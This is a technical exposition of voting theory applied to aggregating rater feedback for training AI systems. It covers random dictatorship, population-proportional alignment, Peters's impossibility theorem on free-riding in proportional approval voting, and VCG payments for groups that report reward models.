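On this panel, a random dictatorship selects A 60% of the time and B 40%. It uses only the first choice of one randomly drawn rater, so the minority gains nothing by putting A last. Each group gets its proportional share no matter how the other groups rank the answers below their favourites.

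The developer can pick one rater at random and train the whole system to that person's taste, or pick a new rater at random for every question. Each rater has the same expected utility either way. But with a single pick, there is a 60% chance that the minority never sees its favourite, so the system's actual replies are proportional only if the developer picks a new rater for each question.

In 1977, Gibbard extended his work on strategyproof voting to rules that use chance. Suppose there are at least three answers, raters may rank them in any order, and the rule uses only the rankings. If the rule always chooses an answer that everyone ranks first, and no rater can gain by lying, whatever utilities underlie their ranking, then the rule must be a random dictatorship.

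The condition about unanimous first choices rules out the previous section's rule, which draws a rater at random and tosses a coin between that rater's two favourites. That rule is strategyproof, but half the time it picks the drawn rater's second choice, even when the whole panel agrees on the first.

### Impact space

Gibbard's theorem applies when raters can rank the outcomes in any order. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a narrower case, in which each rater assigns a fixed value to every feature of an answer, and find that more rules are strategyproof in that case. They assume that each question has two possible answers and that the developer knows how often each question will come up.

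They summarise a system by its impact, which is an average over all questions. For each question, they subtract one half from the probability that the system gives the first answer, then multiply the result by the difference in features between the first answer and the second. To get a rater's utility, they multiply the impact on each feature by the value the rater places on it and add up the results. A system that tosses a coin on every question has zero impact, so it gives every rater zero utility.

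Suppose there are three equally common questions. In question 1 the first answer has one more unit of detail than the second, in question 2 it has one more unit of warmth, and in question 3 it has one more unit of each. A system that always gives the first answer has an impact of one third on each feature. A rater who values each feature at 1 gets a utility of two thirds.

The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, called the impact space. Its corners are the impacts of systems that answer every question with certainty. Utility is linear in impact but not in the model's parameters, so the developer can first find the best impact with standard optimisation methods and then look for a model that produces it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every impact strictly inside the shape corresponds to exactly one model (ignoring parameters that do not affect the model's answers).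 A model can only approach the impacts on the boundary, because Bradley–Terry probabilities never reach 0% or 100%.

In this setting they prove that a large family of rules, which they call voting by issues, is strategyproof. The developer uses each rater's reported values to work out which answer that rater would choose on each question, then decides each question by those votes. The voting rule can be any in which an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote decides. Raters gain nothing by exaggerating, because only the direction of a preference counts. Lying about the direction can only move the result away from the answer the rater prefers, and a truthful report casts the rater's vote for the preferred answer on every question.

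This family includes majority vote on each question and random dictatorship, which gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. The table compares the two rules for three raters on the three questions.

| | Value of detail | Value of warmth | Utility under majority votes | Utility under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
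| Rater 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

All three raters do better under majority votes. Rater 2 loses the question about warmth and rater 3 loses the one about detail, but each wins the other two. The lottery gives both of them a chance of winning the question they would have lost, but also a chance of losing elsewhere. As with a median on each feature, majority votes benefit everyone only because different raters are outvoted on different questions. The lottery gives even a group that is always outvoted a share of the answers.

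### One model in place of a lottery

A literal random dictatorship might need a separate model for each rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can use its own randomness in place of the random choice of a rater and give every rater the same average utility as the random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

The single model can differ from the lottery on individual questions. In the three-rater example, the lottery gives the first answer 67% of the time on questions 1 and 2, and always on question 3, where all three raters prefer it. The single model gives it 76%, 76% and 91% of the time. Every rater's average utility is the same under both, but in 9% of its replies to question 3 the model gives an answer that no rater prefers. A developer who has promised a group its share of replies on a particular subject would therefore have to check that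 subject separately.

### When pooled feedback works like a lottery

Pooled training can have the same effect as a lottery even if nobody plans one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a pooled model gives each rater the same average utility as a protocol that picks a rater at random for each question and copies that rater's choice. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, the protocol is voting by issues and therefore strategyproof. If the same mix of raters also judges every question, it is a random dictatorship.

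This result differs from the Borda example, in which pooled feedback rewarded a lie, because the two use the same fitted scores but make different assumptions about how the system is used after training. In the Borda example, the system always gives the highest-scoring of several answers. In the lottery result, it chooses between two given answers with the probabilities that the scores imply, and it faces the same questions in use as in training.

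To see how much this matters in the five-rater panel, suppose the system is asked to choose between A and B, A and C, and B and C equally often, and that it follows the fitted probabilities.

| Share of all replies | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Minority reports B, C, A | 40% | 47% | 13% |

Each share is the answer's Borda score divided by 15, the total number of points. A rater gives two points to one answer, one to another and none to the third, and can't do better than giving the most points to their favorite. The lie that made B the outright winner now adds nothing to B's share and only shifts some of A's share to C, which the minority likes least.

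The protection depends on the system having only two answers to choose from. If it can pick any of the three, starting from equal probabilities and with β at 1, the same lie raises B from 40% to 51% and C from 0% to 11%. A minority rater who values C at zero gains from the lie if they value A less than about half as much as B. A chatbot that composes its own reply is closer to this case, and developers who train it strongly towards high scores push it towards always giving the top answer. The lottery result is therefore weak evidence that pooled feedback resists manipulation in deployed chatbots.

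Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if raters choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, a rater always gains by overstating the strength of their preferences, even when there are only two answers. The more they overstate it, the more they gain. If one of five raters has a 1-point preference for A over B and picks A every time instead of 73% of the time, the system's probability of choosing A rises by about 5 percentage points. For a rater with a 5-point preference, the rise is only about 0.1 percentage points, because they already pick A almost every time when answering honestly.

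In the first version of their paper, from August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues judged that misreporting was not a major issue for chatbots, but they expected it to matter more as AI systems take on decisions that people openly fight over.

### Estimating shares from pooled comparisons

With three or more answers, pooled comparisons do not reveal how many raters put each answer first. Kim and colleagues show this with two panels:

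- On the first, a third of raters rank A, B, C, a third rank B, A, C, and a third rank C, A, B.
- On the second, two-thirds rank A, B, C and one-third rank C, B, A.

On both panels, A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C, each by two to one. A random dictatorship would give each answer a third of the time on the first panel, but on the second it would give A 67% of the time and never give B. A developer who has only the pooled comparisons can't tell which panel they came from. This problem doesn't arise with two answers, since the share of raters who prefer an answer is also the share who put it first.

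The developer could record who made each choice. Kim and colleagues instead propose a method that needs no information about individual raters or groups. They start from the fact that raters who put an answer first will choose it over every rival. The group can therefore be no larger than the answer's lowest share of the vote in any comparison. They use this upper limit in place of the unknown group size and make each answer's probability proportional to it:

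probability of an answer = its lowest vote share / the sum of all answers' lowest vote shares

For the two ambiguous panels, the lowest vote shares are 67% for A and 33% each for B and C. The method gives A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each, a compromise between the two lotteries. An answer's probability is always at least its group's true share divided by the sum of the lowest vote shares. Here the sum is 4/3, so every group gets at least 75% of its true share. Developers can calculate this minimum from their own data.

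No method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee much in every case. If every comparison is evenly split, half the raters might love one answer and the other half hate it, and the data would not show which answer it was. Kim and colleagues prove that the guaranteed fraction can't exceed 2 divided by the number of answers, which is 20% with ten answers.

### How much a group can gain

On the five-rater panel, this method gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, in proportion to the raters' three-to-two split. These percentages don't change when the two minority raters falsely put A last, because A still gets 60% of the votes in its worst comparison and C still loses every vote against B.

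The method is not strategyproof, however. Suppose the raters on the first ambiguous panel who like B best report B, C, A instead of B, A, C. A's lowest vote share falls from 67% to 33%, and all three answers get equal probabilities. B rises from 25% to 33%, which is the group's true share, and C rises by the same amount. If these raters value C at zero and A at less than half of B, they gain.

Kim and colleagues prove a limit on such manipulation. If w is a group's share of the panel and u is its favourite answer's lowest vote share, the group can't raise that answer's probability above

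u / (u + 1 − w)

This is never more than (1 + w)/2, so a group of 40% can't push its favourite above 70%. The first formula often gives a tighter limit. By contrast, they give an example under the Borda count in which a group of 45% takes its favourite from never winning to always winning by falsely ranking a rival low.

This is weaker than strategyproofness because it limits how far a group can raise its favourite but does not remove the incentive to try. It also treats a group's utility as the probability of its first choice. Raters who care about their second and third choices may have other reasons to lie, as the value placed on A in the example shows.

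### Tests of population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues tested the method, which they call population-proportional alignment, on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They drew 100,000 comparisons from these rankings in each of 50 runs. They compared it with ordinary RLHF and with Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in pairwise votes.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest fraction of its share that any group received |
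|---|---|---|
| Population-proportional alignment | 59.9% | 49% |
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0% |

The method also has an adjustable setting that makes it favour answers with broad support more strongly. As the researchers increased this setting, the win rate rose to match RLHF's and the smallest groups' share fell to zero. They prove that this conflict is unavoidable, because a rule that always chooses an answer that would beat every rival by majority vote must ignore the raters who prefer something else.

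They also simulated one group at a time misreporting. This raised the probability of the group's favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under their method with a mild setting of the adjustment. RLHF gives one film all the probability, so its average is what one would see if about one group in sixteen raised its favourite's probability from 0 to 100%. The low average therefore doesn't mean that manipulation is harmless under RLHF.

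The results for language models are less encouraging. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions about favourite colours using comparisons from 1,000 simulated raters. The worst-served group received 9% of its share, compared with nothing under direct preference optimisation. But picking one of the ten colours at random would guarantee every group at least 10%. The model's win rate was 62%, against 86% under direct preference optimisation.

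In a second test, GPT-4.1 simulated two groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population, that preferred different levels of expertise or different styles. The worse-served group's answers rose from 13% to 14% of its proportional share for expertise and from 38% to 50% for style, while win rates fell by about one percentage point. GPT-4.1 also classified the answers, which added noise. The film experiment supports the theory, but the language model experiments do not yet show that training can reliably produce proportional answers.

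### What the lottery costs

Random dictatorship can fail to choose an answer that suits everyone, as in the five-rater example behind the 1/k limit on summed welfare. Suppose two raters each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.9. Random dictatorship gives each of them 0.5 on average, while the compromise would give each 0.9.

Population-proportional alignment does somewhat better here. Each of the three answers wins half the votes in its worst comparison, so each appears a third of the time and both raters get 0.63. Giving some probability to second choices helps the raters, but it also gives them a reason to lie. If the compromise were worth only 0.3 to one of them, that rater could raise their utility from 0.43 to 0.5 by ranking it last, which would remove it from the lottery.

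The loss can be much larger when a few people have strong preferences. Suppose a setting runs from −1 to 1, nine raters each gain 1 unit of utility per point, and a tenth loses 10 units per point. Summed welfare is highest at −1, where it is 1. The lottery produces an average setting of 0.8, where summed welfare is −0.8, compared with 0 for a coin toss between −1 and 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every random dictatorship can fall arbitrarily far short of the best possible result in this way. This doesn't contradict the 1/k guarantee for random dictatorships, which assumes that no rater values any answer below zero.

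A proportional share thus does little to protect a tiny minority that faces serious harm. Harm-bounded alignment would protect the tenth rater, but it gives raters a reason to look worse off than they are.

The same researchers used four sets of real choices to calculate how much summed welfare a random dictatorship with equal chances would lose compared with the best possible system. They also measured how lopsided opinion was, as the average gap between the shares of people on the majority and minority sides. A gap of 60 percentage points means an 80–20 split.

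| Choices | Average gap | Loss of summed welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Which language model answer is better | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41 points | 41.8% |

The lottery loses more welfare when opinion is more evenly divided, because it picks the minority's choice more often. If every question about language model answers had split 80–20 and everyone had cared equally, the loss would have been 40%. The actual loss of 26% suggests that opinion was most lopsided on the questions with the most welfare at stake. The loss becomes extreme when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, but none of the datasets had this pattern. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good and differed over how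 much they mattered.

The losses look large because these percentages measure how much of the possible improvement over a coin toss the lottery gives up. In the earlier example of 60 raters against 40, a random dictatorship achieved 87% of the highest summed welfare when each rater's rejected answer counted as zero, but it gave up 80% of the possible improvement over a coin toss.

The figures also depend on the assumption that each feature's value is constant and adds to the others. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked this by adding squared terms, which allow a feature to matter less or more as its amount rises. Choosing the best system under the simpler assumption reduced summed welfare by at most 4% in any dataset.

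When raters were consistent, utilities varied less from person to person under the random dictatorship than under ordinary RLHF or a system that maximised total welfare. The random dictatorship therefore lowers total welfare but distributes it more evenly.

### Why no rule has every advantage

Economists have also asked whether a different lottery could avoid the loss without rewarding lies. Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong studied this in 2005 for people who only sort options into acceptable and unacceptable. They left open whether a strategyproof and efficient rule could give everyone some chance of an acceptable option, and Florian Brandl and colleagues proved in 2021 that no such rule exists.

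Suppose five raters mark which of four answers they accept. Rater 1 accepts A and C, rater 2 accepts A and D, rater 3 accepts B and C, rater 4 accepts B and D, and rater 5 accepts only A. Each rater wants the highest possible chance of an answer they accept. The table shows three rules, each with a different weakness.

| Rule | Result with truthful reports | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give the answer that most raters accept | A 100% | Raters 3 and 4 get nothing |
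| Draw a rater, then give the most widely accepted answer on their list | A 60%, B 20%, C 10%, D 10% | Not efficient |
| Maximise the product of all raters' chances | A 60%, B 40% | Not strategyproof |

The second rule (which splits ties evenly) is inefficient because giving A 70% and B 30% would raise rater 5's chance of an acceptable answer from 60% to 70% and leave the others' chances unchanged. But it never rewards lying, and the inefficiency in this example is small. Under the third rule, rater 1 can gain by pretending not to accept A, which will get a large share anyway. The rule then gives A and C a third each and B and D a sixth each, so rater 1's chance rises from 60% to 67%.

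The 2021 theorem shows that some panel will always expose one of these weaknesses, but not how much a rule has to give up. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) measure this loss for rules that use only rankings in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*. To score a policy's proportional fairness, they compare it with every possible alternative. For each alternative, they divide each rater's utility from it by that rater's utility from the policy, then average these ratios over the panel. The policy's score is the highest of these averages, and 1 is ideal. In the example with a compromise worth 0.9, the lottery scores 1.8 and the compromise scores 1.

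The best score a rule can guarantee rises, and so gets worse, as the number of answers, m, grows. It rises in proportion to log m without strategyproofness, and at least in proportion to √m with it. For summed welfare, when each rater's utilities add up to 1, the corresponding rates are √m without strategyproofness and √(m log m) with it. Ignoring the unknown constants, strategyproofness with 10,000 answers worsens the fairness guarantee by a factor of about 11 and the welfare guarantee by a factor of about 3.

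The harmonic rule comes close to both strategyproof limits. Half the time, it picks an answer at random. Otherwise it picks in proportion to points, with each rater giving 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third, and so on. As with the Borda shares, raters can decide only which answer gets which points, so lying gains nothing. In the compromise example, both raters get 0.62 instead of the random dictatorship's 0.5. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because the harmonic rule sometimes picks other answers even when every rater has the same first choice. For a chatbot, that would mean deliberately giving some answers that the whole panel considers bad.

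## Choosing several outputs so that each group is represented

A lottery gives each group its share only over many replies. A system can instead show several answers at once, so that a minority's answer appears every time. Developers face the same kind of choice when they ask raters to pick a short list of principles for a chatbot, or train several reward models instead of one. In each case the set has a limited size, so groups compete for places in it.

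### Ensembles of reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes training a small ensemble of reward models, each with a weight. For every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward models that score the first answer higher should match the share of raters who prefer it. The developer trains a policy on each reward model and can then show users one answer from each policy. The developer doesn't need to know which rater made which choice.

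The number of reward models needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared gap between the two shares. This average can be small even when the ensemble ignores a small group. If 10% of raters disagree with the rest about every pair, an ensemble that ignores them has an average squared gap of only 0.01. The researchers also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views without increasing the average much, but this could remove a small minority's only reward model.

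Even an ensemble that matches the pairwise results perfectly doesn't guarantee that a group's favourite will appear. The previous section described two panels with identical pairwise results, where a third of raters put answer B first on one panel and nobody did on the other. An ensemble can match those results with or without a reward model that puts B first.

The model treats raters' recorded choices as their true preferences, so its guarantees don't cover misreporting. Voting theorists have studied that problem in a simpler setting, where people vote directly on which options to include.

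### Approval voting and its proportional version

Suppose raters mark every answer they find acceptable, and the system can show k answers. Under approval voting, it shows the k answers with the most marks. Under proportional approval voting, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s, it shows the set of k answers with the highest total score. Each rater adds 1 point to a set's score for the first answer in it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The Chamberlin–Courant rule counts only the first approved answer, so each rater adds at most 1 point.

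An example in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) shows how much these rules differ. Ten raters choose five answers. Six approve the same five answers, and two approve only answer P. The last two both approve answer Q, and each also approves one answer that nobody else approves.

| Rule | Credit for a rater's first, second and third approved answers | Places for the six | Places for the other four |
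|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Proportional approval voting | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 1, 0, 0 | 1 to 3, depending on the tie-break | 2 to 4 |

Under proportional approval voting, the majority's first answer adds 6 points, its second adds 3, its third adds 2 and its fourth would add 1.5. P and Q add 2 points each, so both add more than the majority's fourth answer would. Under Chamberlin–Courant, the majority has no further influence once one of its answers is selected, even though it makes up 60% of the panel.

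Approval voting is strategyproof if raters care only about how many approved answers the set contains. Marking an answer can only help that answer, so a rater has no reason to leave out an approved answer or add a disliked one. Raters may have a reason to misreport if they love one approved answer and merely tolerate another, because marking both might help the second displace the first.

### Free-riding

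Proportional approval voting gives raters a reason to hide their support for popular answers. Suppose two raters approve {a, b}, two approve {a, c}, and the system shows two answers. The sets {a, b} and {a, c} both score 5, and the tie-break favours c, so the raters who approve b get only one answer they approve.

If one of them leaves a unmarked, the scores change as follows.

| Set shown | All truthful | One b supporter hides a | One rater on each side hides a |
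|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| {a, c} | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| {b, c} | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The lie makes {a, b} the winner, so the rater who told it now gets two approved answers. This is free-riding, because the rater relies on the others to get answer a chosen. The rule counts the rater's mark for b in full instead of half, as if none of their approved answers had been chosen yet. Under a max-min rule, raters gain in much the same way by understating how satisfied they are.

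In the last column, a supporter of c misreports in the same way. The rule then selects b and c, leaving out the only answer that all four raters like. No rater gets more than one answer they approve of, although two raters would have gotten two if everyone had reported honestly.

A rater can also misreport in the opposite way, by marking answers they don't like. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, notes that a rater can't gain under proportional approval voting by adding such answers to a truthful ballot.

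### Peters's impossibility theorem

Peters proved that no change to the scoring can remove free-riding while keeping even a minimal form of proportionality. Let n be the number of raters, m the number of candidate answers and k the number of places. The theorem applies when k is at least 3, m is at least k + 1, and n is a multiple of k. No rule that takes approval ballots and returns a single set without using chance can then have all three of these properties:

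- **Proportionality.** Suppose the panel divides into blocks, so that any two raters approve either exactly the same answers or none in common. If at least n/k raters approve one answer and nothing else, that answer gets a place.
- **Strategyproofness.** No rater can leave approved answers off their ballot and, as a result, keep every approved answer they would have had and gain another.
- **Weak efficiency.** If at least k answers have some support, an answer that nobody approves doesn't get a place.

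The proportionality condition asks for very little. With 30 raters and three places, it protects ten raters who all want one particular answer, provided nobody else wants it and the rest of the panel also divides neatly into blocks. It promises nothing to raters who approve several answers, and it never entitles a larger group to a second place. The strategyproofness condition is also weak, since it covers only free-riding and counts a lie as successful only if the rater loses nothing. (Peters added the efficiency condition in a later revision, after readers found a gap in the original proof.)

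The core of the proof is a case with three raters, four answers and three places. Each rater is a third of the panel, so a rater who approves only one answer, which nobody else approves, is entitled to have it chosen. Suppose rater 1 approves a and b, rater 2 approves c, and rater 3 approves d. Then c and d get places, and the third goes to either a or b. The two are interchangeable, so assume it goes to a.

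Now suppose rater 2 likes a as well as c. The result must still be {a, c, d}, because otherwise rater 2 could get both answers by hiding a. Next, suppose rater 1 hides a and marks only b, so the rule must now include b. If it also kept a, rater 1 would have gained b by free-riding. The rule must therefore drop a and show {b, c, d}. The same reasoning leads from each row of this table to the next.

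| Rater 1 approves | Rater 2 approves | Rater 3 approves | The rule must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | c | d | a, c, d |
| b | a, c | d | b, c, d |
| b | a | c, d | a, b, d |
| b | a, d | c | a, b, c |
| b | d | a, c | b, c, d |
| b | c, d | a | a, b, d |
| b | c | a, d | a, b, c |

If rater 1 then approves a again as well as b, the result must stay {a, b, c}, or rater 1 would gain by hiding a. But rater 3, who approves a and d, gets only a. By hiding a, rater 3 can recreate the first row, where the rule shows both a and d. So however the rule fills the places, someone on one of these panels can free-ride.

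Peters found the chain with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. He extended the result to larger cases by copying raters, adding answers that nobody approves, and adding one rater and one answer for each extra place.

### Extensions of the theorem

The condition that n be a multiple of k limits the impossibility result, since a real panel could avoid the condition by dropping one rater. For some small panels that don't meet it, the solver found rules with the required properties, but Peters suspects that none exist for larger panels. He proves that no rule works for any panel of at least k² raters if the rule must give a place to any answer that is the sole choice of more than n/(k + 1) raters. With three places, the threshold is a quarter of the panel and the result covers every panel of nine or more.

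The impossibility still holds for the same numbers of raters, answers and places when rules may return several tied sets, as Kluiving, de Vries and colleagues show in *Analysing Irresolute Multiwinner Voting Rules with Approval Ballots via SAT Solving*. They assume cautious raters, who lie only if every set that could win afterwards is at least as good for them as every set that could have won before. They also require full efficiency, meaning that no other set would suit some raters better and none worse, and they consider every kind of false ballot.

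An earlier theorem by Conal Duddy, from 2014, needs only three answers and two places, and it also covers rules that choose the set by lottery. Peters restates it for rules without chance. Suppose one camp approves only x, and a second camp with one more member approves y and z. Duddy's version of representation requires the rule to give x a place for at least one size of the first camp. No rule can meet this requirement while also satisfying strategyproofness and a mild efficiency condition.

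Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, asked whether it helps if one option can take several places, as a party does in a parliament. This is closer to an ensemble with a fixed number of equally weighted reward models, two of which could be the same. They show that no rule that treats raters alike can both be strategyproof and give each block of single-option voters its proportional number of places, if there are at least three places and four options and the number of raters is a multiple of twice the number of places. Their form of strategyproofness is stronger than Peters's, because it rules out any false ballot that wins more places for options the rater approves. The smallest proof they could extract involved 635 different sets of ballots, so they checked it with proof-verification software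 instead of writing it out.

### Cases that escape

When only one output is chosen, approval voting is both proportional and strategyproof, because the proportionality condition then protects only a unanimous panel. Approval voting also meets both conditions when two outputs are chosen and the number of raters is odd. But the proportionality condition then protects only groups that include more than half the panel, so it doesn't protect minorities.

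The theorem also allows rules that fix the groups beforehand. Lackner and Skowron, in *Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules and Strategic Voting*, point out that a rule can divide voters and candidates into districts and hold a separate approval vote in each. A developer could do the same with declared groups of raters, reserving some places for each group. Raters would then have no reason to hide approvals. However, only the groups the developer chose would be protected, and raters could gain by claiming to belong to another group.

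If the places can be divided into arbitrary fractions, the conflict disappears, as it did for the lotteries in the previous section. A developer who can set any weights on the reward models in an ensemble is therefore better off than one who must fill three equal places. Delemazure and colleagues also note that if there are as many places as raters, each rater can fill one without regard to the others. On a larger panel, the developer could draw k raters by lot and let each fill a place. This is strategyproof if repeats are allowed, but with three places, a group making up a third of the panel would get no place about 30% of the time.

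Repeats waste space when a system shows several answers to a user, but forbidding them lets raters free-ride again. Suppose the system randomly draws a rater who approves {a, b}, then one who approves {a, c}, and for each picks the alphabetically first answer they approve that hasn't already been picked. If both vote honestly, the system picks a and c, of which the first rater approves only a. If the first rater hides their approval of a, the system picks b and then a, and the first rater approves both.

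Restricting preferences may also help. If the answers lie along a line and every rater approves an unbroken stretch of it, Peters's computer search finds no contradiction in small cases, but he doesn't describe a rule that works in general.

Delemazure and colleagues weaken strategyproofness instead, requiring only that raters with no approved option in the result can't gain by lying. Among rules that score a set by how many of its members each rater approves, Chamberlin–Courant is the only one that always both meets this condition and includes any option that is the sole choice of n/k raters. A rater with nothing in the winning set already gives full credit to every set that contains an option they like, so a false ballot can't raise those sets' scores. Once the winning set contains one option a rater approves, however, the rule gives no extra credit for others they like, so they have a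 strong reason to hide their approval of that option.

### How often someone could gain

An impossibility theorem can hold even if only one panel would let a rater gain by misreporting. Lackner and Skowron measured how common such panels are by generating 1,000 random elections, each with 24 voters, eight candidates and four places to fill. Each voter approved two randomly drawn candidates in the first experiment and three in the second. The table shows the percentage of elections in which at least one voter could gain from a false ballot.

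| Rule | Two approvals each | Three approvals each |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 0% | 0% |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | 65.9% | 84.8% |
| Proportional approval voting | 70.8% | 81.1% |
| Satisfaction approval voting | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Monroe's rule | 92.4% | 100% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 95.4% | 100% |

Phragmén's and Monroe's rules also represent groups in proportion to their size. Satisfaction approval voting splits one vote equally among the candidates a voter approves. Lackner and Skowron consider all rules that score a set by how many of its members each voter approves and how many candidates that voter approved in total. They prove that approval voting is the only strategyproof rule of this kind, apart from the trivial rule that always declares every set tied.

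The ranking suggests that rules become easier to manipulate as they favour small groups more strongly. Chamberlin–Courant, which favours them beyond proportionality, is among the most manipulable, and its two step-by-step variants score about the same. To test the pattern, Lackner and Skowron ran smaller elections with six candidates and three places. They used a family of rules in which each further approved winner is worth 1/p of the one before. The rule is approval voting at p = 1 and approaches Chamberlin–Courant as p grows. The share of manipulable elections rose with p, apart from some fluctuations. The pattern has exceptions, however. Satisfaction approval voting is easy to manipulate although it resembles ordinary approval voting, and Monroe's rule is far more manipulable than the other proportional rules.

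These percentages overstate the danger to a real panel. Lackner and Skowron count even a slight improvement in the set of tied winners as a success, and they acknowledge that this makes manipulation common. Random ballots also produce close contests, since eight candidates share only 48 or 72 approvals. And an election counts as manipulable if just one of its 24 voters can manipulate it. If voters' chances were independent, a 5% chance each would produce the 71% figure for proportional approval voting. The differences between rules are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

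### How much a rater must know

The voters in those simulations could use everyone else's ballots to find a lie that helped them. Sinay and Gonen ask how many other ballots a rater has to see before free-riding becomes safe, meaning that it might gain the rater an approved answer and can't lose one, whatever the unseen ballots contain. Under proportional approval voting, n/k ballots (rounded up) can be enough. If the rater knows that this many others approve only a, then a is certain to get a place, and the rater can leave it unmarked. If the rater knows at most n/(k + 1) − 1 ballots, with n/(k + 1) rounded down, leaving an approved answer unmarked is never safe, because a rival could be so close behind that the rater's mark decides which one gets the place.

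With 100 raters, a rater might need to see 25 ballots to free-ride safely if the system shows four answers, but only ten ballots if it shows ten answers. Showing more answers allows smaller groups to be represented, but it also makes safe free-riding easier.

Sinay and Gonen propose a family of rules that reduces the problem by giving up some proportionality. A rater's j-th approved answer counts d/(j + d − 1), so d = 1 gives proportional approval voting and larger values move the rule towards ordinary approval voting. The table applies their guarantees to 100 raters and ten places.

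| d | Credit for first, second and third approved answers | Size of group entitled to representation | Known ballots at which free-riding is still never safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 1, 3/4, 3/5 | 30 | 19 |

If the size of the smallest protected group doubles from 10 to 20, a rater can safely be allowed to know only six more ballots. The guarantee never extends to more than half the panel's ballots, however large d is.

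Raters who judge AI outputs may still misreport strategically, even though they usually don't see each other's ballots. Not seeing them guards only against lies that carry no risk, and a rater may accept a small risk. Raters may also be able to tell that an answer is popular just by reading it. A clear, accurate and polite answer will probably be selected without their help, and "don't mark what will win anyway" is an easy rule to follow.

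On a large panel, one rater who follows this strategy will rarely change the result, but a group can. Suppose 40 raters approve {a, b}, 60 approve {a, c}, and the system shows two answers. With honest ballots, proportional approval voting selects a and c. If 21 of the 40 hide their support for a, it selects a and b, so the minority gets two approved answers and the majority gets one. If the majority votes honestly, the minority takes little risk, because a would keep its place even if 39 of them hid their support for it. But if two majority members also hide their support for a, the system shows a and c again. If 19 or more do, it shows b and c, and a is excluded even though all 100 raters approve it.

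## Making exaggeration costly with payments or vote budgets

Under the rules described so far, a rater who misreports risks nothing worse than a less favourable result. A developer can discourage misreporting by charging raters money when they change the outcome, or by giving them a limited number of votes to spread over many questions. Either way, a minority that cares strongly can outweigh a majority that cares little.

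### Paying for the loss imposed on others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment is named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Raters report how much each outcome is worth to them in money, and the developer picks the outcome with the highest total. Each rater then pays an amount equal to the loss they imposed on the others. That loss is the highest total the others could have had without that rater, minus the total the others get from the chosen outcome.

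Suppose three raters each prefer answer X by 1 unit of money, and a fourth prefers Y by 5. Y wins by 5 to 3. Without the fourth rater, the others would have gotten X, which is worth 3 to them in total, so the fourth rater pays 3 and comes out 2 ahead. The other three pay nothing, because removing any one of them would not change the result. If Y were worth only 2 to the fourth rater, claiming 5 would still win, but the rater would pay 3 for something worth 2.

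Claiming 50 instead of 5 would also cost 3, so the size of the claim matters only if it changes the winner. After the payment, a rater is left with their own true value for the outcome plus the value the others report for it, minus an amount the rater can't influence. The rater therefore wants the outcome with the highest sum of those two values, and the rule picks it if the rater is truthful. This makes the rule strategyproof and means that a truthful rater never ends up worse off than if the developer had ignored them.

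VCG maximises summed welfare, so it protects a minority only if its members care more in total than the majority does.

### Groups that report reward models

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a platform that trains one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The platform maximises the members' total average score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. No score can be negative, and each group's scores must either add up to 1 or have a maximum of 1, so a group can't gain influence by scaling up all its scores.

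Without payments, honesty is rarely the best strategy. A group that prefers some answers to others but places some value on even its least favourite gains by understating that answer's value, whatever the other groups report. The proof assumes that the trained system gives every answer at least a small chance. If the least favourite is already worth 0, Sun and colleagues prove that the group still gains by misreporting under a further condition, which they argue is very likely to hold.

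Suppose two groups have one member each. Group 1 values answer A at 1 and B at 0.5, while group 2 values B at 1 and A at 0. The original system gives each answer half the time, and the drift penalty has a strength of 1. Group 1 can misreport by claiming to value B at 0.

| | Group 1 is truthful | Group 1 misreports |
|---|---|---|
| System's chance of giving A | 38% | 50% |
| Group 1's true value | 0.689 | 0.750 |
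| Group 1's payment | 0.028 | 0.120 |
| Value minus payment | 0.661 | 0.630 |

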